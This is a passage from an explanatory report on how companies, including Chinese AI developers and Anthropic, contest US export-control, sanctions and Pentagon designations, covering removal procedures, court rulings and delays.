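2. The company had no other way to get its claim under the statute reviewed.
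3. BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

The third condition is especially hard to meet because an ordinary misreading of the law or dispute about the facts is not enough. Katsas quoted an earlier decision that compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

Changji also argued that BIS had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulations require for a listing. The judges rejected the argument, and they also doubted that a company could use this kind of lawsuit to enforce an agency's regulations. That doubt could matter more to other companies than the result. If a later court agrees with it, listed companies would need a constitutional claim to enforce the main requirement for the evidence behind a listing.

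The ruling did not settle whether BIS had denied Changji due process. The company made that claim in its lawsuit but did not rely on it when asking for the injunction. Apex could therefore still raise the issue if it could show enough ties to the United States to have constitutional rights.

From November 2024, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) presumed that goods made by Esquel Group and two of its other subsidiaries were barred from the United States unless the importer could prove otherwise. A separate task force on forced labor made that decision. It means that the government had come to suspect more of the group than the subsidiary BIS first listed, but it does not prove that BIS was right about the Changji mill in 2020.

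### AI developers on the list

BIS has listed several Chinese AI developers. It added SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. In early 2025 it added Zhipu, which develops large language models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. BIS linked both to China's military modernization.

It is not publicly known whether any of the three has asked to leave. A developer could file a request, wait a year and be refused, and outsiders would learn of it only if the developer told them. Miller & Chevalier counted one removal between March 2025 and June 2026, which was Arrow's, so no AI developer left the list in that period.

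These developers would find it difficult to copy Sandvine's approach. Sandvine could stop selling to Egypt and focus on other markets, but SenseTime would have to turn away police forces in its own country, where the government could punish it for refusing. A company in that position may be unable to meet the committee's conditions even if its managers want to.

Zhipu and the Beijing Academy would also find it hard to rule out military use. Both have released models that anyone can download, so they can't control who runs them. Either could offer to end particular research partnerships or let outsiders audit its contracts, which would help if BIS were worried about those. But if BIS's concern is that capable Chinese models help the Chinese military no matter who builds them, a developer could address it only by no longer building capable models.

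Arrow's approach is more realistic for a developer that BIS has confused with another company, or whose shareholder BIS has misidentified, because records can resolve such mistakes regardless of what the developer's models can do.

### Companies that the government chose not to list

Political considerations also affect which companies go on the list. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the committee had approved more than 100 companies for listing the previous year, but Commerce had not published the listings. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. Because a listing takes effect only when Commerce publishes a rule, they could keep buying American goods on the same terms as before.

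Reuters attributed the delay to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. People familiar with the matter said that since late 2025 he had wanted to avoid listing Chinese companies because he feared escalating tensions with China. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. American carmakers, chipmakers and defense companies need rare earth minerals from China, and a large group of new listings could have put that supply at risk.

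A State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. If this is true, the delay let a dangerous customer keep buying. Reuters also quoted Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, who said that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool. Some of the other companies were obscure, and American suppliers might not have known that the committee considered them a threat.

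Even if the allegations are false, DeepSeek cannot ask the committee to remove it from the list, because it is not on the list. It learned from the press, if not earlier, that several departments had voted against it, but it had no official explanation to respond to. Cautious suppliers might refuse its orders because of the report alone, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed after the government asked for sales records. If Commerce publishes the listing later, some of the evidence behind it could be more than a year old.

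In response to the report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian criticized the list and urged the United States to stop politicizing trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The Chinese state-owned newspaper also quoted expert opinion that the delay, if the report was true, was a positive signal for relations. By holding back listings to preserve a truce, the administration made it easier for Beijing to argue that the list had never been only about security.

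There is less evidence that companies have come off the list through trade talks. BIS published Arrow's removal on the day it suspended the Affiliates Rule, and Akin Gump's *New Updates for 13-Nov-2025* (2025) notes that the suspension followed talks between the United States and China. The suspension is a much clearer example of bargaining than the removal, because Arrow had received its letter more than three weeks earlier and BIS had a factual reason to remove the company. BIS may have published both on the same day only to clear its paperwork.

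### Foreign policy tools and factual accusations

Defenders of this system can reply that a listing is a tool of foreign policy, not a verdict. It imposes no fine, and no foreign company has a general right to American technology. On this view, the government can reasonably remove a company that reforms, even if the original accusation was true, and postpone a listing that would provoke retaliation. The government has to consider matters such as protecting a supply of minerals, which would not be a proper reason for a court to delay a judgment.

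The D.C. Circuit's decision in Changji's case supports much of this argument. Judge Katsas wrote that courts owe the executive branch substantial deference on foreign affairs and national security, which made it even harder for the company to win.

But BIS needs specific facts as well as foreign policy reasons to list a company, and it often accuses the company of specific conduct, such as forced labor at Changji or hidden shipments by Atempo. Banks, suppliers and cloud providers may act on these accusations. The company suffers much of the harm of a guilty verdict before it can contest the facts.

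The list also works poorly for changing companies' behavior when they don't know why they are on it. Sandvine could change its business because it knew that officials objected to its sales to repressive governments. A company that knows only that it poses a "significant risk" has little idea what to change. Even Access Now, which thought BIS had removed Sandvine too early, wanted clear criteria for removal.

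The government can therefore explain the facts it relied on and correct any errors in them while keeping its discretion over when to list a company and what reforms to demand. For example, foreign policy may affect whether the government should restrict a Hong Kong distributor of electronic parts, but not whether Arrow owns that distributor.

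## Petitions to the US Treasury for removal from a sanctions list

An American cloud provider can lawfully rent servers to a company on the Entity List, but not to one on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the SDN List, which covers people, companies, ships and aircraft that the government links to terrorism, weapons programs, hacking, drug trafficking or hostile governments. A company on the SDN List can petition OFAC for removal. It can also ask a judge to review the evidence, which companies on the Entity List generally cannot do.

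### What an SDN listing does to a compute customer

A listing freezes all of a company's property within US jurisdiction, and US persons may not deal with the company unless OFAC allows it, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). An American provider must therefore stop serving a listed AI developer at once, whatever the contract says about notice. It cannot wait for the outcome of a petition, even if it believes OFAC has made a mistake. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, a provider that continued the service could owe a penalty of twice the service's value or several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater, and a willful violation is a crime.

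The provider must also freeze whatever it holds for the customer. If a developer had prepaid $2 million, the provider would have to hold the money in a blocked account and could not refund it or keep it for itself. The developer's data and saved models may also count as frozen property. If so, the provider would need a license from OFAC before handing over a copy.

OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024) require all US persons, including cloud companies as well as banks, to report any frozen property they hold. They must also report transactions they reject because of sanctions, including sales of services.

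Like BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, an older Treasury rule that remains in force extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. An AI startup could therefore lose its servers because OFAC listed an investor.

### The two grounds for removal

The delisting procedure is in section 501.807 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A listed company can argue that OFAC lacked a sufficient basis for the listing or that the circumstances behind it have changed.

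OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* requires a company arguing insufficient basis to show that there was no basis for the sanction at the time of the listing, using evidence that existed then. A developer that OFAC listed because of a shareholder could win with a share register showing that the shareholder had sold the shares before the listing. A developer accused of training models for a missile program would find it harder. Its best evidence would probably be its usage logs, which may be in the cloud account that its provider has just frozen.

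A petition can argue that circumstances have changed, for example because a director has resigned or the company has stopped the activity that led to the listing. The company can also propose reforms, but OFAC does not accept a proposal in place of an actual change. Buying out a listed shareholder carries legal risk because it means dealing with a blocked person. OFAC warns that such transfers can trigger new sanctions and advises companies to coordinate with it first.

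A company must rebut every ground for its listing. If OFAC listed it under two executive orders, it stays on the list if it disproves only the allegations under one. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) notes that the company bears the burden of proof throughout.

### The portal, the courtesy document and the questionnaires

Companies used to petition by email, in no set format. On June 29, 2026, OFAC (2026) opened an online Reconsideration Portal. It hopes the portal will replace much of the slow exchange of questions and answers that followed each petition. A company must describe its business, shareholders, directors, senior officers, subsidiaries and real estate. OFAC estimates that the form takes about an hour to complete, which cannot include the time spent collecting evidence.

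A listed company can also use the portal to request a "courtesy document", which OFAC describes as a redacted list of the sources behind the listing. This gives the company less information than a statement of reasons would. A developer might learn from it that OFAC relied on a certain news article, but not which claim in the article mattered or whether classified evidence supported that claim. However, OFAC usually announces new listings in press releases that describe the alleged conduct, so most listed companies know more about the case against them than Apex did.

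Lawyers mostly agree that the courtesy document has little value. Troutman's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) warns that OFAC will rarely disclose much of use, and that asking for the document may make it harder to get fuller records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government files. OFAC's questionnaires tend to be a better guide to its concerns, but OFAC sends them only after the company files its petition.

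OFAC typically sends the first questionnaire within 90 days of opening a case, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. More may follow, and a lawyer quoted by ACSS (2017), an association of sanctions specialists, described several rounds months apart. OFAC may deny a petition solely because the company missed a deadline or answered incompletely. The company can ask for a meeting, which would be the quickest way to clear up a misunderstanding about how a cloud contract works, but OFAC may refuse.

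OFAC itself decides the petition. ACSS reported that reviews took place in OFAC's Office of Global Targeting, which also builds the cases for new listings. Officials there know the file best, but they also have the most reason to defend the listing.

OFAC must send the company a written decision at the end of its review. The regulation does not require the decision to include reasons, though Morgan Lewis says that OFAC explains the basis for its denials. A company whose petition is denied can request a courtesy document about the denial and can apply again at any time. But it must bring new arguments or evidence, or OFAC may just refer it to the earlier decision, as OFAC (2026) explained when it opened the portal.

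### Deadlines for the company, targets for OFAC

The table sets out the time limits that Global Sanctions describes.

| Stage | Time limit for OFAC | Time limit for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the petition is complete | Aims for 7 to 10 business days | None |
| First questionnaire | Typically within 90 days | The date OFAC sets, with extensions at its discretion |
| Further questionnaires | None | The date OFAC sets, with extensions at its discretion |
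| Consulting other agencies | None | Not involved |
| Decision | None | Not involved |

Neither of OFAC's two figures is binding. Paulsen, Maloney and Thibideau (2026) confirm in *Sanctions 2026* that no fixed period applies to the decision. Troutman says decisions often take well over a year and sometimes several. The portal may save some time at the start, but it does not speed up consultations with other agencies or the review of intelligence. OFAC warns in its *Best Practices for Delisting Petitions* of delays because of a high volume of petitions.

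The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to decide matters brought to them within a reasonable time, and a court can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Judges give agencies a lot of leeway under that standard, especially on national security. A company that wins such a case gets only a decision on its petition, which may be a refusal.

For an AI developer, a two-year wait could be as damaging as a permanent ban, because its model would be out of date by then.

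### Customers confused with a listed name

A customer whose name merely resembles one on the list should not file a petition. OFAC tells these customers to contact its Compliance Hotline. Providers screen customers with software that compares names, so a false match can occur even if no official made a mistake. If the provider has only paused the account, it can compare a registration number or date of birth with the list entry and restore service itself.

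A false match is harder to undo once the provider has frozen money and reported it to OFAC, because the provider then needs OFAC's permission to release it. In May 2024 OFAC expanded its release procedure to cover any property, not only funds, and to cover typographical and similar errors as well as mistaken identity. But it allowed only whoever had frozen the property to use the procedure. Under that version, a wrongly matched customer had to either persuade the provider to file a request or apply for a license. The provider had little reason to hurry, since it faced no penalty for leaving the money frozen. In October, OFAC (2024) responded to public comments on this part of the regulations in a final rule.

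OFAC expects about 9,700 applications a year for the release of frozen funds, according to its paperwork statement *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*. Many will come from people whose money OFAC meant to freeze, so the figure does not measure mistakes. It suggests, though, that far more people dispute a particular payment than dispute a place on the list.

### How many companies petition and how many leave

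OFAC expects about 300 delisting petitions a year, 15 times as many as the 20 removal requests that BIS expects. Much of the difference is probably because an SDN listing does far more damage than a place on the Entity List. The government added 1,764 people and companies to the SDN List in 2025, according to CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), or about six for every petition OFAC expects in a year.

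OFAC estimates that each petition takes a lawyer three hours and costs about $218. That might be enough for a simple case of mistaken identity, but it would not cover the kind of petition Troutman recommends, with documents answering each accusation and outside verification of any reforms.

OFAC does not report how many petitions it grants. When it invited comments on the portal, one commenter asked it to provide statistics on outcomes and workload, and to give petitioners the exhibits from the government's file at the start. OFAC adopted some of the suggestions, such as clearer steps and document uploads, but said technical and budget limits kept it from adopting them all. Those limits are a poor reason to withhold the statistics, because OFAC could count its grants and refusals in a spreadsheet.

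The number of names removed from the list does not measure how often petitions succeed, because many are removed for reasons unrelated to petitions. The US government lifted sanctions on more than 500 Syria-related parties in 2025 after the Assad government fell. In May 2026, OFAC removed 76 entries as outdated. It removed 84 more in July (Mion, 2026, *Treasury removes more than 80 people, companies from sanctions list*) and announced a third round on October 5 (OFAC, 2026).

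The entries OFAC removed in May included dead people, scrapped ships and defunct criminal networks. Few of those removals helped anyone trying to run a business. But OFAC also removed some people it had listed more than ten years earlier with too little identifying information for reliable screening. Those removals help innocent customers with the same names, who cannot easily disprove a match with an entry that has no date of birth.

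A 2024 audit by the Treasury's inspector general, *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements*, found that records of decisions to list people were not always complete or closed on time. Poor records make it harder for a later official to check the original reasoning when a petition arrives, though they do not show that the decisions were wrong.

### Rusal and En+: removal after a change of control

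In April 2018 OFAC listed the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and a group of companies he controlled. They included Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminum producers, its parent company En+, and the power company EuroSibEnergo. OFAC listed the companies because of who owned and controlled them. Aluminum prices jumped, and OFAC repeatedly extended temporary licenses that let customers keep dealing with the companies.

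The companies negotiated their removal from the list. Deripaska reduced his stake in En+ from about 70% to just under 45% and accepted a limit on how many shares he could vote. Independent directors became a majority of the En+ board, and the companies agreed to report regularly to OFAC. Deripaska himself stayed on the list. OFAC notified Congress of the plan in December 2018 and removed the companies in January 2019, less than ten months after listing them. A resolution to stop the removal won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed.

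Opponents in Congress doubted that Deripaska had given up control, because his relatives, a charitable foundation he had set up and a Russian state bank also held shares. The Treasury replied that independent trustees would vote many of those shares. Outsiders could check the disputed facts, such as who owned which shares and who could vote them. An AI developer with a sanctioned majority owner could use the agreement as a model, though it would probably have to restrict the owner's influence as well as reduce the stake below 50%.

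Rusal's case is less useful for understanding how OFAC treats an ordinary petitioner. The listing had disrupted the world aluminum market and alarmed European governments, because factories in their countries needed the metal. OFAC therefore had its own reasons to settle quickly and to let some trade continue in the meantime. A startup with 40 employees has no such leverage. The case also doesn't show whether OFAC is willing to admit an error, because the companies got off the list by changing their ownership.

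### Judicial review and secret evidence

A company can sue if OFAC denies its petition, or challenge the listing in court without petitioning first. Paulsen and colleagues write that companies usually struggle to win under the Administrative Procedure Act because courts presume that OFAC's decisions are valid. OFAC needs only reason to believe its accusations, so a judge may uphold a listing without deciding that they are true. A company that wins can get off the list, but the Act does not allow damages for the business it lost.

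Like Rusaviainvest, the company may never see the most important evidence, because the sanctions statute allows OFAC to show classified material to the judge privately. Suppose OFAC relied on an intercepted message saying that one of a developer's engineers worked for a foreign army, but the translator had confused two people with similar names. A judge reading the message alone would have no reason to suspect the error, which the company could spot in a minute.

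Two appeals court rulings limit this secrecy. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit considered the case of an Oregon charity whose assets OFAC had frozen in February 2004, seven months before listing it. OFAC had three reasons for acting but told the charity only one over the next four years. The court held that OFAC had violated due process by failing to give adequate notice and by not trying to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence, for example by providing an unclassified summary. Allen points out in *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions* that OFAC has to give the reasons itself, because a correct guess by the listed party does not count as notice.

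The charity nevertheless stayed on the list. The judges found enough evidence to support the listing and concluded that better procedure would not have changed the result. Courts call such a procedural failure a harmless error. The doctrine avoids pointless repetition, but it means a listed company can prove OFAC treated it unfairly and still stay on the list. It also requires judges to predict what the company would have said about evidence it never saw.

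In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind the president's order blocking its wind-farm purchase. Ralls had been able to submit documents and answer questions during a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but the court held that this was not enough because the company had not known what evidence it needed to rebut. The ruling came almost two years after the order and did not give Ralls back its wind farms. The two sides settled in 2015.

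A listed AI developer could cite *Ralls* to argue that a redacted list of sources is not enough. If OFAC relied on an unclassified report, the developer needs the report and not just its title. But both Al Haramain and Ralls had property in the United States, and few listed parties can rely on the same constitutional rights. Of the more than 20,000 parties OFAC had listed since 1994, Allen counted only 158, less than 1%, with a US registration or address. He considers the constitutional protections adequate for that group, given the importance of national security. He is more concerned about everyone else, because courts have been willing to consider giving foreign parties similar protection under the Administrative Procedure Act but have not yet done so.

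### Tornado Cash: a victory on the meaning of the law

Tornado Cash is software that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. OFAC listed it in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder stolen money. GitHub took down the project's code and suspended accounts belonging to its developers. GitHub restored the code in September, after OFAC clarified that Americans could still publish and discuss it.

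The delisting procedure did not suit software that ran without an operator. Six people who had used Tornado Cash sued instead, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in the trial court but won their appeal in the federal Fifth Circuit in November 2024.

The case depended on the meaning of "property" in the sanctions statute, which lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The core of Tornado Cash consisted of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody, including their developers, could alter or switch off. The judges reasoned that nobody could own these programs, because nobody could stop anyone else from using them. OFAC therefore had no power to block them, even if its claims about North Korea were true.

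OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, nearly four months after the ruling and more than two and a half years after the listing. The Treasury then argued that the removal had made the lawsuit moot. The trial judge disagreed because OFAC could otherwise have listed the software again, and in April he barred OFAC from enforcing the original designation. A court order can therefore give a listed party protection that a voluntary removal cannot.

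Judges defer to OFAC on facts and intelligence, but they decide for themselves what a statute means. The Supreme Court reinforced this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Few AI developers would benefit, because it is clear that OFAC can list a company and that servers and bank accounts are property. A model that anyone can download might raise a question like the one about Tornado Cash, since its developer cannot take back the copies. If the developer won that argument, sanctions would no longer cover the model, but the developer still could not rent American servers.

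### Who holds the evidence and sets the pace

Allen mainly criticizes OFAC for holding nearly all the information. It chooses the evidence, decides how much to disclose, and can show a judge material that the company cannot answer. It also sets deadlines for the company but has none of its own. Allen adds that the United States has been slower to remove names than other governments and international bodies that impose sanctions.

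The Treasury replies that removal is part of the purpose of sanctions. OFAC says on the portal that its effectiveness depends partly on its willingness to remove people, that the ultimate goal is to change behavior, and that it removes people and property every year after a thorough review. These statements are good evidence that listings are not meant to be permanent. Rusal's new ownership structure shows that a listed company may accept large changes to get off the list.

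But that purpose also supports faster decisions. If a company gives up a profitable contract and then waits two years for an answer, other listed companies have less reason to follow its example. The emphasis on behavior also offers little to a company that did nothing wrong. It has no behavior to change, so it can argue only that there was an insufficient basis for listing it, and this is the argument for which it most needs to see the evidence.

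Some removals have been very fast, and OFAC did not explain why. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says* (2025) reports criticism from Justyna Gudzowska, a former OFAC legal adviser. She pointed to allies of Myanmar's military government, whom the administration delisted two weeks after the junta reportedly requested it in a letter praising President Trump. The administration said the delistings were unrelated to the letter. Antal Rogan, a Hungarian official listed for corruption in January 2025, was off the list by April.

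Gudzowska said well-connected targets had always been able to hire lobbyists, but officials from several agencies used to examine the evidence anyway. She suggested Congress could require OFAC to give a reason for every removal, but worried that a new statutory process might make removal harder for people listed by mistake. A short public explanation need not make removal harder if OFAC writes it after the decision, and it would help a delisted company persuade cautious banks and cloud providers to accept it as a customer again.

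OFAC could also reduce the harm of a long review without promising a faster decision. It already licenses dealings that sanctions would otherwise forbid, as it did for Rusal's customers. It could license cloud providers to preserve a petitioner's data and to release the logs and contracts the petitioner needs for its case. The petitioner would still have no computing power, but it could answer OFAC's questions and could resume work with the preserved data if OFAC removed it from the list.

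## Xiaomi and Anthropic in court against government designations

OFAC can take more than a year to answer a petition from a company on its sanctions list. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and home electronics, got off a different US list in just over four months by suing. The Defense Department had named it a "Communist Chinese military company" on January 14, 2021, in the last week of President Trump's first term, and a federal judge blocked the decision eight weeks later. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, challenged US government designations in two court cases, winning one and losing the other.

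### The evidence against Xiaomi

An executive order of November 2020 barred Americans, after a transition period, from trading shares of companies on the list (Thompson Hine, 2021). Xiaomi could still buy American goods, but it stood to lose its American investors.

The law at the time covered companies that China's armed forces or a Chinese ministry owned or controlled, and companies "affiliated with" either. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, and on an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry for his contribution to the country's development.

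In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this evidence far too weak. He read "affiliated" to require effective control or common ownership, and Xiaomi was a publicly traded company controlled by its founders. 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award.

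The judge issued a preliminary injunction on March 12, 2021, three days before the ban on buying Xiaomi's shares was due to begin. The government then negotiated with Xiaomi instead of appealing, and on May 25 the court canceled the designation with both sides' agreement. President Biden took office six days after the designation, and his officials probably found it easier to drop a decision they had not made.

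Xiaomi won because a judge compared the evidence with the legal definition. Apex, on the Entity List, generally cannot get that kind of review.

### DJI, Hesai and the newer list

The Pentagon now publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" under a newer law, section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. It must update the list every year through 2030, and the June 2026 version added more than twenty parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). A listed company cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security and loses access to some Energy Department funding. The law does not stop a cloud provider from renting servers to a listed company, although a cautious provider might refuse.

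The newer definition is much broader. It covers a company that contributes to China's defense industry and knowingly receives help through science and technology programs that China's military planners started. The drone maker DJI, on the list since October 2022, challenged its January 2025 listing. The government's evidence of Chinese help included DJI's status as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". A news article reported that these centers received subsidies and tax breaks, and the department inferred that DJI did too.

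In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, decided on August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit accepted that inference. Xiaomi's award had not been enough under the older law, but similar recognition helped keep DJI on the list because Congress had added government assistance to the definition. A court can review whether a company meets the criteria but cannot narrow them.

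DJI did win on another point. The department had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defense industry. The trial judge had relied instead on evidence from elsewhere in the file, but a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The appeals court left DJI on the list but sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the secret explanation and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should get some access to it.

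DJI's due process claim failed because of how its lawyers argued it. A damaged reputation alone does not entitle a company to due process. The company must also have lost a legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts, or have been largely shut out of its line of business. DJI argued only that it had been shut out, which a company that dominates the world drone market could not show.

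Four days later, Hesai won with an argument that DJI had not made. Hesai makes laser sensors for self-driving cars and had been on the list since January 2024. The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) holds that automatic exclusion from government contracts, combined with the damaging label, requires due process. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted. The department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision.

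The government argued that a company warned in advance might hide its ties to Beijing by moving assets or concealing its ownership. The court wanted a specific reason to expect this of Hesai, which was publicly traded and already knew the department was watching it. The government also argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not shown what evidence it would have submitted. The judges refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference, especially since the department had added new grounds when it relisted Hesai in October 2024.

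But Hesai also stayed on the list while the Pentagon gave it the procedure it should have had earlier. After more than two years of litigation, Hesai had won a chance to answer the evidence. By then the Pentagon had listed it again, in June 2026, so a successful reply to the 2024 decision might not be enough to get it off the list.

A company can still win on the facts. On August 7, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company. He found factual flaws in all three of the department's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

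An AI developer on this list might care far more about losing its cloud provider than about selling software to the Pentagon. But under these rulings, it would have an easier due process claim over losing the right to compete for government contracts. To base a claim on losing its provider, it would have to show that the label had largely driven it out of business.

### How the Pentagon came to designate Anthropic

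American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

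Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise either declare the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

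The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on the social network X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he called the decision final. His department then prepared two formal designations, each under a different law.

| | 2010 authority (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
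|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate the technology an agency buys |
| Notice to the company before the decision | Not required by the statute | Required, with 30 days to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Other safeguards | Consultation, a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Similar findings and an explanation to Congress |
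| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| What Anthropic received | A letter on March 4, dated the day before, with 30 days to appeal | A notice on March 4; the determination itself on March 19 |

A brief that Anthropic (2026) filed with the D.C. Circuit gives the dates for the 2018 act, and *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes the 60-day limit. Under both laws, Anthropic learned of the formal decision only after Hegseth had made it. It had known for months that the department disliked its contract terms, but it did not see the department's argument that Claude was dangerous until after it had sued.

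The government had little experience with either law before Anthropic's case. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

### Whether Anthropic could have lost its compute

The formal designations concerned what the military and its contractors could buy. In a post on X, Hegseth went much further, prohibiting any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

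Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Under a literal reading of the post, they had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. SpaceX, which now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, launches military satellites and would have faced the same choice. Anthropic could therefore have lost its computing power without any official ordering a cloud company to close its account.

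Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco suspended the directives and the first designation on March 26, so the post was in force for 27 days. Her later opinion describes frightened customers. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The opinion does not describe any cloud company withdrawing compute or threatening to.

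Government lawyers soon told the court that the designation under the 2010 law did not stop contractors from using Claude outside their military work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban in the post, but he never withdrew it. A smaller developer might have lost its provider in those first weeks, because a cloud company with large military contracts would have had little reason to risk them for one small customer.

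### The ruling in Anthropic's favor

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the department had complained in its risk memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

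The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in private. Judge Lin noted that the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and raised no security concern. Michael had also emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal. The email was hard to reconcile with his memo from two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

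For the due process claim, Judge Lin applied the three-part test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and relied on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier. The risk of error was high because the four-page memo rested on a misunderstanding. Michael had written that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department and outside cloud companies test each new version before approving it.

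Anthropic could have explained this quickly. Michael and Amodei had exchanged emails for three months, but the record contains no discussion of Anthropic as a security risk before the dispute became public. The government dropped the claim during the lawsuit and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Judge Lin replied that the department decides when to install new versions, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first.

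She also found that the department had ignored safeguards in the 2010 law. Hegseth asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered them. Regulations required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The only analysis of whether Anthropic was dangerous therefore came from its opponent in the negotiation. This is a much more serious conflict of interest than a provider's staff reviewing a suspension they imposed.

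Judge Lin canceled the designation under the 2010 law and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the wider ban. She left the Pentagon free to use ordinary contracting to stop buying Claude. Anthropic won a stronger remedy than Hesai because Judge Lin had found the designation unlawful in substance as well as procedure.

### The ruling against Anthropic

Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) pointed out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that the designation under the 2018 act remained in place. Anthropic had challenged that designation separately in Washington. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case but agreed to hear the case quickly.

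On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, who had also written the decision against Changji Esquel, wrote the majority opinion. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

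The two courts applied different definitions. Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might commit sabotage, and she found nothing to support that. The 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person". On a broad reading, a supplier that shapes a model's behavior for its own reasons could pose a risk without hostile intent. That reading would cover many AI developers, since all of them shape how their models behave.

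In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA objects that the decision leaves contractors unsure what could make them a risk.

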